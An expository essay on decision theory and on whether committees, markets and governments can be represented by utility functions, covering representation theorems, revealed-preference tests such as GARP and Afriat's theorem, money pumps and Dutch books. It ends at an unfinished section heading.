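# Can groups, markets and societies be agents? Utility functions, revealed preference and the representation theorems

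## What would it mean for a group to have a utility function?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options a chooser prefers. Earlier economists mostly took utility to be an amount of pleasure, and explained a preference for tea over coffee by the greater pleasure tea gave. In 1909, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, so social scientists should keep to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), his argument reversed the order of explanation, making preferences the basic notion and the numbers a way of recording them.

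A committee feels no pleasure, so on the older view it is hard to see how it could have a utility function. On the newer view it might have one, because a committee, a market or a state produces outcomes, and an observer can record them and check whether any set of numbers fits them. Here, a "collective decision system" means any arrangement by which several choosers produce joint outcomes.

### Options and preferences

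An option is one of the things a chooser could end up with, described so that taking it excludes the others. A household can have both a dog and a cat, so "a dog" and "a cat" are not options in this sense, but "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog" are. A preference relation is a record of which options a chooser ranks at least as high as which others. Someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, but does not rank coffee at least as high as tea, strictly prefers tea. Someone who ranks each at least as high as the other is indifferent, like a shopper choosing between two identical cartons of milk.

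Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of options, counting indifference as a ranking. A diner who can compare any two dishes on a menu has complete preferences over it. Few diners have or need complete preferences, because someone who knows she wants the soup most doesn't have to rank the fish against the pie.

Preferences are transitive if the rankings chain together, so that someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as cocoa, also ranks tea at least as high as cocoa. People's preferences can fairly easily fail to be transitive. If 1,000 cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker who dislikes sugar is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

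The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives another example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An academic in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. If a dean charges him $20 per swap, three swaps bring him back to his original offer with $60 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together cost them money and gain them nothing.

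A preferential gap is the absence of any ranking between two options. It is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases a person asked which option she prefers will say "neither". The philosopher Elliot Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tells them apart by improving one option slightly. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and adding one more bill to either pot makes them prefer it. A person may have no ranking between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Any improvement ends indifference, but a gap can remain after some improvements. The distinction matters especially for groups, because gaps arise readily when members want opposite things.

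### From rankings to numbers

In its weakest form, a utility function represents only the order of preferences. If a child prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to lemon, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because the distances between the numbers carry no information. If the child neither preferred one of two flavors nor found them equally good, no numbers could represent that, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

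Choices among gambles also show how strong preferences are. Suppose the child can have either vanilla for certain or a gamble between strawberry and lemon, and she is indifferent when the chance of strawberry is 75%. If lemon is set at 0 and strawberry at 1, vanilla has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so it is hard to justify adding one child's numbers to another's.

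The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the gamble gives outcome o with probability p(o), its expected utility is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes. A gamble with a 60% chance of strawberry and a 40% chance of lemon has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Vanilla has a utility of 0.75, so the child takes it. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which patterns of choice can be described by such numbers, in results called representation theorems.

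An observer can usually see only what people choose, not what they prefer. Revealed preference is the ranking that the observer infers from what someone chose when she could have had something else. For example, a shopper who buys pears when apples are the same price reveals a preference for pears. The inference depends on how the observer describes the options. In an example from the Stanford entry, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices contradict each other if the option is described as "an apple" both times, but they are consistent if the apple she declines is described as "the last piece of fruit", which a polite guest leaves.

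An outcome is dominated if another available outcome is better in some valued respect and worse in none. Paying £4 for a coffee is dominated if the same counter sells the same coffee for £3. A Pareto improvement is a change that some member of a group prefers and no member opposes. Two passengers make a Pareto improvement if they swap seats because one wants the window and the other wants the aisle.

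### A committee, a market and a government

*Why Subagents?*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019), describes a committee that has to choose a pizza and can act only if everyone agrees. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other cares only about getting mushrooms. If they start with plain cheese, they will accept either topping. Once they have pepperoni, the first member vetoes a swap for mushrooms, and once they have mushrooms, the second vetoes a swap for pepperoni. A chooser who was indifferent between the toppings would accept either swap if it were free, but this committee refuses both.

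Giving the two toppings the same number does not work, as Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) show with a third topping in *Why Not Subagents?*. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy; David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them vetoes any swap that involves anchovy. If toppings that the committee does not rank had equal numbers, anchovy would have the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal numbers too, but both men prefer pepperoni, so no utility function over toppings fits this committee.

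In a market, the members own things separately and trade at common prices. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Nate Soares, 2023) describes a market of two people, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. Its figures contain a calculus error, so this example uses rounder ones that make the same point. Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse, so with p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice wants to maximize p²m and Bob wants to maximize pm². Suppose they own 100,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms between them, and an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the trade happens, because it multiplies her p²m by 1.28. If Bob owns nearly everything, it doesn't, because it would multiply his pm² by 0.4. Whether the market trades therefore depends on who owns the goods, even when the total stock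 is the same, so no utility function over total stocks can describe it.

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in the same dialogue that total stocks were the wrong options to look at. A market may well treat "Alice gains the peppers" differently from "Bob gains the peppers", and its preferences, if it has any, are over which goods each person gets. Erna's apple raised the same issue on a smaller scale. Much of the disagreement about groups is over which options an observer should list, though a group may not rank all the options even on a better list.

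A government with a budget looks in some ways like a single chooser. It has limited revenue, faces prices for hospital beds, road surfacing and fighter aircraft, and produces one document with figures in it, much as a household ends the month with one set of receipts. But ministries bargain over those figures, a legislature votes on them, and elections change who does the bargaining and voting. When this year's budget seems to contradict last year's, the government may have chosen inconsistently, or different people may have chosen.

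### Fitting a utility function, resisting exploitation, being an agent

People make three claims about such systems and often confuse them. The first is that the system is representable, meaning that some utility function fits its choices. The second is that it is unexploitable, meaning that no outsider can extract a sure gain by trading with it. The third is that it is an agent, meaning that it has aims and acts to bring them about. The confusion usually starts with the idea that anything that fails to maximise a utility function must be wasting something. People then reason that whatever survives in competition doesn't waste things, so it maximises a utility function and is therefore an agent with a goal.

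Simple cases show that being an agent, having a utility function and being safe from exploitation are different properties. The academic with the three contracts is exploitable and no utility function fits him, yet he is plainly an agent, though one who negotiates badly. A marble in a bowl fits a utility function very well if lower positions are given higher numbers, but hardly anyone would say it has aims. The committee with the anchovy problem has no utility function over toppings, yet nobody can exploit it for money. It accepts a change only if neither member objects, so each step leaves both members at least as well off as before, and no series of steps can bring them back to where they started with less money. Whether such a committee misses gains it could have had is a separate question.

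It is also somewhat unclear what counts as exploiting a group. Suppose one friend thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and another thinks it is 20%. An outsider sells the first friend, for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and sells the second, also for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. Each friend thinks the ticket is a bargain, but the outsider takes in £1.40 and pays out £1 whatever the weather, so together the friends lose 40p. A group can therefore be certain to lose money even when every member is careful. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, distinguish this general kind of arbitrage, which requires dealing with two or more players at once, from arbitrage against a single player.

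Definitions can also obscure the problem. Wentworth and Lorell use "agent" for a system that chooses its actions to maximise some utility function. By that definition, being representable by a utility function and being an agent are the same thing, which leaves no question about how they are connected. In the ordinary sense of "agent", we still have to ask how fitting a utility function bears on resisting exploitation, and how either bears on being an agent. The relation is easier to see in a single chooser, so it makes sense to start there before asking how much of it applies to groups.

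### Where the question came from

Economists were the first to treat a group as a single agent, largely for convenience. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote of a "representative particular", a single dealer who stood in for a class of competitors, and in 1890 Alfred Marshall followed with a representative firm. The modern version is the representative agent, a single imagined chooser whose choices or welfare would match those of a whole population. According to *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018), it became standard after 1976, when Robert Lucas's critique of existing policy models led economists to build their models from individual choices.

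Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, is more critical of the motive. Economists were confident in their model of one person, who maximises utility within a budget, and they wanted an economy that settles into one stable equilibrium. They had no result showing that many such people would produce such an economy, so they assumed that the whole economy behaves like one person.

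Wentworth recalls that he began with the question "what's the utility function of the world's financial markets?" Large financial markets are the standard example of a system that outsiders cannot reliably take money from. If unexploitable systems maximise something, then so do these markets, and finding out what they maximise would be central to understanding them.

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a market is unexploitable but has no utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on how wealth is distributed within it. Soares persuaded him otherwise, arguing that members capable enough to see a joint gain will find some arrangement for taking it, and the group will end up acting as one agent. Wentworth and Lorell now taunt economists by saying that if there is no representative agent, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

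Kirman sees no plausible formal reason to expect a group of maximisers to behave like a single maximiser. Jackson and Yariv prove that, for the utility functions economists commonly use, a varied population has no representative agent of the same type. There is a related dispute about individuals. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete and transitive preferences, while Thornley denies that any theorem shows that an agent who avoids dominated outcomes must have a utility function.

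The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three competing views of what preferences are. Mentalists hold that they are states of mind, which people have and institutions lack. Behaviourists hold that they are patterns in choices, whether a person or an institution makes those choices. Functionalists hold that an institution has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour has to include them.

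## Which patterns of choice fit a utility function?

Mentalists, behaviourists and functionalists disagree about what a preference is, but they can all use the same representation theorems. The theorems differ mainly in how much an observer has to know. Some require a ranking of every possible gamble, while others require only a finite record of purchases and prices.

### Ranking a list of options

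On a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive. One such function assigns each option the number of options ranked strictly below it. If a diner ranks soup first, fish and pie equal second, and salad last, soup gets 3, fish and pie get 1 each, and salad gets 0. This works because, by transitivity, everything ranked below the fish is also ranked below the soup, and the soup has the fish below it as well. Conversely, preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

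If a chooser breaks either condition, the counting still produces numbers, but they don't match the chooser's choices. Each of the academic's three contracts has exactly one other ranked below it, so all three get 1. That would make him indifferent between them, yet he pays $20 to swap one for another. The pizza committee ranks mushroom below pepperoni and nothing below mushroom or anchovy, so pepperoni gets 1 and the others get 0. According to those numbers, the committee should swap anchovy for pepperoni, but David vetoes that swap.

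Counting the options ranked below each one fails on an endless list, because there can be infinitely many of them. *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives a proof that instead numbers the options one at a time. A new option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. If it beats all the earlier ones, it gets the highest number plus 1, and if it loses to all of them, it gets the lowest minus 1. Otherwise it gets the number halfway between those of the earlier options ranked just above and just below it. There is always a number halfway between two different numbers, so the procedure can always number the next option.

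When options vary continuously, complete and transitive preferences may not fit any utility function. A regulator has such preferences if she always picks the plan with the lowest risk of death and looks at cost only to break exact ties. At each level of risk, cheaper plans need higher numbers than more expensive ones, so each level needs its own stretch of the number line. But the line cannot hold as many separate stretches as there are levels of risk. In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a complete and transitive ranking of such options has a continuous utility function exactly when the ranking is continuous, which means roughly that small enough changes to two options never reverse a preference between them. In practice this matters little. If the regulator rounds risks and costs to a fixed number of decimal places, her options can be put in a list, and a utility function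 fits.

*Choice, Preferences and Utility*, lecture notes from Columbia University, gives two conditions for inferring a ranking from a person's choices when there are finitely many options and her choices from every menu are known. First, if she picks an option from a large menu, she must also pick it from any smaller menu that includes it. Second, if she would be happy with either of two options on a small menu, she must find both or neither acceptable on any larger menu that includes them. Erna, the polite dinner guest, breaks the first condition because she takes the apple when there is also an orange but declines it when there isn't.

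If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness seems to follow automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that this assumes people always have to choose something. Even then, completeness may not follow. The pizza committee always ends up with some pizza, but whether it gets pepperoni or anchovy depends on which it had to begin with. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and on that view completeness is a substantive requirement. *Decision Theory* questions whether everyone should be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. A cabinet makes comparisons like that in every budget, whether or not its members have a settled view.

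### Gambles with known odds

Utilities that record only the order of preferences can't be used to compare risky choices. In another example from the encyclopedia, one coin toss decides between options with utilities of 2 and 4, and another between options with utilities of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four options unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second toss now has the higher one. We therefore can't use the averages to work out which toss the chooser would prefer.

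In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by starting from preferences between gambles. They proved that a chooser's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: she ranks every pair of gambles.
- Transitivity: her rankings of gambles chain together.
- Independence: if she strictly prefers X to Y, she also strictly prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
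- Continuity: if she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that the child choosing ice cream will find some gamble between strawberry and lemon exactly as good as getting vanilla for certain. For her, that gamble had a 75% chance of strawberry, which gave vanilla a utility of 0.75.

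Now suppose a coin toss decides between vanilla and lemon. Independence lets an observer replace vanilla with the gamble that is equally good, so the coin toss is worth the same to her as a 37.5% chance of strawberry, with lemon otherwise. Every gamble over the three ice creams reduces in this way to some chance of strawberry. She prefers the gamble with the higher chance, so she would give up the coin toss for a 40% chance of strawberry. The chance of strawberry is also the gamble's expected utility, which for the coin toss is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. The rule that people average utilities therefore follows from the axioms and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

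Much of the argument about the theorem concerns independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that violate it. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, they take the 10% chance. The second problem differs from the first only in that both options have an 89% chance of nothing in place of an 89% chance of $1 million, and under independence this shared change shouldn't affect the choice. Maximizing expected utility can't produce both choices, because taking the certain million requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be larger than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and taking the 10% chance requires it to be smaller. These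 people may still rank all gambles completely and transitively, so some utility function can represent their ranking, but the utility it gives a gamble won't be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

The utilities are unique once someone fixes the zero and the unit. If lemon is 1 and strawberry is 5, vanilla has to be 4. The child's choices determine that the step from lemon to vanilla is three times the step from vanilla to strawberry, whatever the scale. They don't determine how her scale compares with another child's, even if the two agree about every gamble, so anyone who wants to add up the utilities of a group's members needs something besides their choices to convert between the scales.

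Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that completeness might fail because a person or an organisation might be unable to rank two options, and they thought it was a question of fact how often this happens. They also thought that a theory without completeness was possible, but that it would have to give each option a list of numbers instead of one. Such a list would suit the pizza committee fairly well, with one number for each member.

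### When nobody supplies the odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles come with stated odds, as in roulette. Firms, juries and governments mostly have to act without stated odds. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how an observer could infer probabilities as well as utilities from choices. In his theory, a chooser ranks acts. An act is anything that leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. For example, a bet on rain might pay £10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

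Someone who would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if the home team wins presumably thinks rain is more likely. An observer can measure how likely she thinks rain is by having her compare the bet on rain with bets on a wheel that is equally likely to stop anywhere. If she is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if the wheel stops in a region that covers 30% of it, her probability of rain is 0.3. Savage's axioms guarantee that there are events that can be used in place of the wheel. When preferences satisfy the axioms, only one set of probabilities fits them, along with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

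This inference assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather. Suppose a farmer thinks a drought and a normal year are equally likely, but an extra pound would be worth twice as much to him in a drought. He will bet exactly like someone who thinks a drought is twice as likely as a normal year and values money equally in both. An observer who sees only the bets can't tell the two apart.

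Savage's axioms also rule out a common kind of caution. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No probabilities fit this preference, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that economists have representation theorems for such people too. In a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the chooser considers a set of probability distributions and maximises the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. So if a group's choices don't fit expected utility, they may still be representable as maximising something else.

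The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker later replaced Savage's acts, states and consequences with a single ranking of propositions, including propositions about what the chooser does. In their theory, more than one assignment of probabilities usually fits the same choices.

### A pile of receipts

Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every conceivable act, which nobody will observe. Andrews notes that some of the classical axioms, such as continuity, rule nothing out when the list of options is finite. In practice an observer has a limited record, such as what one household bought at certain prices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about such records in 1967, and Hal Varian refined it in 1982.

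Each entry in the record gives the prices someone faced and the bundle of goods she bought. When she buys bundle x, she directly reveals a preference for x over any bundle that cost no more at the time. If she reveals a preference for x over y, and for y over z, she also reveals a preference for x over z through a chain. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), someone who reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, never buys y when x is strictly cheaper.

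Suppose bread costs £2 a loaf and cheese costs £1 a piece, and a buyer takes four loaves and one piece of cheese. The next week bread costs £1 and cheese costs £2, and she takes one loaf and four pieces of cheese. She spends £9 each week, and each week the other bundle would have cost only £6. She therefore reveals a preference for the bundle with more bread in the first week and for the bundle with more cheese in the second, which violates GARP.

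According to Afriat's theorem, the following are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one of each for every purchase t, with every λₜ greater than 0, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- There is a continuous, monotone and concave utility function that the buyer maximises, within her budget, in every purchase.

The conditions in the middle are the Afriat inequalities. The bundle in purchase t is xₜ, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices in purchase t. The utility of bundle t is uₜ, and λₜ is how much utility an extra pound would have brought at the time. So each inequality means that the bundle she didn't buy can be better than the one she did by no more than its extra cost, converted into utility.

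For the bread and cheese buyer, the bundle not chosen costs £3 less each time, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

If she had bought the two bundles the other way round, taking more of whatever was cheap, she would have passed. Each bundle then costs £6 when she buys it, and the other costs £9, so neither purchase reveals which bundle she prefers. The inequalities are now u₂ − u₁ ≤ 3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂. If both λs are 1, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1 satisfy them, but so do u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. To extend either solution to any other bundle x, we compute uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) for each purchase and take the smaller result. This gives two utility functions that both fit her receipts but rank the two bundles in opposite orders.

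A finite record of purchases can't settle the shape of the utility function either. Afriat showed that if the record fits any utility function of a buyer who always wants a little more of something, it also fits a concave one, meaning roughly that extra goods add less and less utility. So purchases alone can't prove that such a buyer's utility function isn't concave. The condition that the buyer always wants more is necessary because someone indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

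Passing GARP also doesn't guarantee consistent beliefs. To check for those, Andrews uses a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), who worked out when a finite record of investments fits a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money. Suppose a couple buys some tickets that pay £1 if it rains and others that pay £1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost £2 and dry tickets cost £1, they buy three rain tickets and two dry ones. Later, when the prices are reversed and they have more to spend, they buy five rain tickets and six dry ones.

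GARP holds here, because the later bundle would have cost £16 at the earlier prices, and the couple spent only £8 then. But someone with a concave utility function who buys more rain tickets than dry ones at double the price must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the later purchase, the couple acts as if dry weather were at least twice as likely as rain. So a utility function over bundles of tickets fits their choices, but no shared belief about the weather fits both purchases. This could easily happen if one of them handles small sums, the other handles large ones, and they trust different forecasts.

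### How badly does a buyer fail?

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how serious a failure is. Afriat's efficiency index does this by multiplying each budget by a number e between 0 and 1, so that a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear, or the upper limit of such values if there is no highest one. The bread and cheese buyer spent £9 when the other bundle cost £6, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67. On one reading, she wasted a third of her money, because each week she spent £9 on one bundle when £6 would have bought the one she chose over it in the other week.

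The money pump index, from Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measures how much a trader could take from her. He buys each bundle at the prices at which it costs £6 and sells it to her at the prices at which she pays £9. He makes £6 from her total spending of £18, so the index is 6/18, or a third. For a longer cycle of purchases, the formula is

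MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the bundle that follows the last one is the first.

The two indices agree about this buyer, but they would disagree if she took one loaf and seven pieces of cheese in the second week, for £15. At the first week's prices that bundle costs exactly £9, the same as she spent, so she still reveals a preference for the bundle with more bread. Her first week's bundle costs £6 at the second week's prices, so GARP still fails. But Afriat's index is now 1, a perfect score, because even the smallest cut to her first budget breaks the tie. The money pump index is 9/24, or 37.5%. As Echenique and colleagues explain, Afriat's index reflects only the weakest link in a cycle, however bad the other links are.

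Andrews proves that this has probability zero if an experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer always spends her whole budget. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when purchases change slightly. Reporting both makes sense for most purposes.

Neither index means much unless we know how well someone would score by choosing at random. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry asked 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 undergraduates to choose one bundle of potato chips and fruit juice from each of 11 lists. Each participant received the bundle they had picked from one of the lists, without knowing in advance which list it would be. They made all their choices in one sitting, so their tastes had little time to change.

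| Group | Share with no GARP violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 26% | 0.93 |
| Eleven-year-olds | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choice, weighted by how often participants picked each bundle | 2% | 0.75 |

Random choice already gets an index of 0.75, so 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds. Still, even the seven-year-olds passed far more often than chance. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that people who pass this test might fail a harder one, so the figures don't show what share of children can choose consistently. The same caution applies to results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Andrews cites tests in which it scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people in comparable experiments, but those tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

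### What a fitting function leaves open

When a utility function fits someone's choices, she chooses as if she were maximising it, but she may be doing something else. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics professors and graduate students as their adult comparison group, and found that they were mainly trying to avoid embarrassing violations of GARP. Most chose bundles at the extreme end of each list because they knew this would satisfy GARP, and cared less about which snacks they got. A utility function with a very high value for one snack might still fit their choices perfectly.

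Probabilities raise a similar problem. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses an argument by Lyle Zynda that whenever someone's choices fit probabilities and expected utility, they also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities, combined with a different rule for valuing options. For example, one could put every belief on a scale from 1 to 10 and adjust the averaging rule to compensate, without changing any choices. Philosophers who think that utilities and probabilities describe something real in a person's mind have to explain why the usual description is the right one, or why the difference is only notation. It is harder to say what would make one description right for a committee, which has no mind of its own.

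Some philosophers still rely heavily on the theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls them the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational people maximise expected utility, because they derive it from modest and plausible conditions. The derivation is valid, but it is no more convincing than its axioms. Someone who thinks the choices in Allais's example are sensible can just as well conclude that independence isn't a requirement of rationality.

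If someone breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, no expected utility function fits her preferences, but she won't necessarily end up poorer. Showing that she will requires a separate argument, usually a money pump or a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens), along with assumptions about which trades people will offer her and how far ahead she thinks. The money pump index is a sum of money, but Echenique and colleagues describe the trader who collects it as a fictional character, and take no side on whether real traders drive such buyers out of the market. The bread and cheese buyer loses £6 only if someone turns up with the right bundles at the right time. If she stopped liking bread between the two weeks, she hasn't wasted anything.

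We can also infer very little about someone's goals from the consistency of their choices. Andrews wants to use these theorems to test language models by giving them many invented bets and shopping problems. GARP has the advantage of being exact, so if a model's answers pass, they are guaranteed to fit some utility function. But he stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible probabilities and terrible goals. Similarly, a ministry that spent its whole budget every year on whatever most enriched the minister's brother would easily pass GARP.

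Before running these tests, an observer has to decide which choices belong to the same chooser. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster should be consistent with its answers in another role. He cites a study by Wen (2025) in which assigning roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models violate GARP considerably more. Nobody can fix a government's role in advance, and Afriat's theorem doesn't determine whether the budgets from before and after an election come from one chooser or two.

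## Does leaving value on the table show that there is no utility function?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that anyone whose behaviour fits no utility function must be giving up something she wants and getting nothing for it. The converse, that visible waste shows there is no utility function, needs a different argument. Both claims depend on what counts as a loss.

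### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky's simplest case is a customer whose preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza are circular, like those of the academic who paid his dean $60. The customer pays a penny for the first of three swaps and nothing for the other two, which is enough to leave him worse off. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have saved him the penny, so the example doesn't show which one he should like best.

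The customer and the academic both treat each offer as if it were the last. If the academic knew the dean's plan, he would take the assistant professorship and stop there, because he would see that the next swap leads back to the full professorship with less money. Gustafsson agrees with this in *Money-Pump Arguments* and changes the order of the offers.

The dean now explains all his offers in advance. He will first offer to confirm the full professorship at once for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship for free, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship for free. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate professorship would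 therefore leave him with the assistant professorship, so he would accept the associate professorship, which he prefers. This means that refusing to pay $20 would leave him an associate professor, and he would rather pay. Thinking ahead therefore leads him to pay for a job he could have kept for free.

The academic could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, although at the last step he would have to turn down a job he prefers. Gustafsson rejects this because he holds that only the options still open should affect a choice. The academic could also say that a job he paid to keep, when he could have kept it for free, is a different and worse job. Gustafsson replies that if people may redescribe outcomes however they like, no series of choices can ever be irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference.

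Some redescriptions pass that test. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. Staying at home looks cowardly to him when he could have gone climbing, but not when he could have gone to Rome. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome. Levy concludes that someone whose choices between pairs form a cycle won't necessarily be dissatisfied with whatever he picks from the full list. This seems right about Maurice, but it doesn't help the academic, who faces his three contracts one at a time.

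Yudkowsky also builds a money pump for people who make choices like those in Allais's example. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with the chances halved, as if a coin toss decided whether they got to play at all. Before the toss, they would pay a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the toss went their way, they would pay another penny to switch back. Foresight helps here too, since someone who knows she will switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not proofs. Gustafsson claims to have full money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

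### Beliefs that lose money

Probabilities that don't add up to 1 can also lead a person to accept bad trades or refuse good ones. Suppose a bettor thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky would ask him for one apple and promise 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. The bettor values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he gives up one apple and gets back 0.8. Someone whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 would value 1.1 apples promised whichever way the coin lands at 0.99 apples, and would refuse to give one apple for them.

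The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out exactly who is open to a Dutch book. As Andrews states the theorem, a bettor gives a probability for each event on a finite list and accepts bets on either side at those odds, with stakes that an opponent picks. The opponent can guarantee a profit if and only if no probability measure agrees with all the bettor's numbers. Andrews measures how bad the numbers are by the highest profit the opponent can guarantee per pound of stakes. If a bettor gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, the opponent can sell the bettor a £1 ticket on heads for 60p and a £1 ticket on tails for 70p. The opponent takes in £1.30 and pays out £1, a profit of 30p on £2 of stakes, or 15p per pound. No other mix of bets guarantees more per pound.

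Less obvious rules of probability follow in the same way. A woman thinks that rain has a 60% chance, that the match has a 70% chance of being off if it rains, and that there is a 20% chance that it rains and the match is off. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. An opponent sells her ten $1 tickets on rain for $6. He also sells her ten $1 tickets on the match being off for $7, with a refund if it stays dry, and buys from her, for $2, ten $1 tickets that pay if it rains and the match is off. He makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

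De Finetti's bettor is odd because he buys and sells at the same price, in any quantity, with anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should do this in real life, and treats the set-up as shorthand for a longer argument about people who want more apples. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to deal with him. Lewis thought the real fault was having contradictory opinions about a single transaction. The bettor with the coin has this fault, because he values two tickets at £1.30 in total when the pair is worth only £1.

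The Dutch book argument constrains beliefs but not preferences, as Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone whose beliefs obey the probability axioms can still have cyclic preferences over pizzas, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### A hospital that could save more lives

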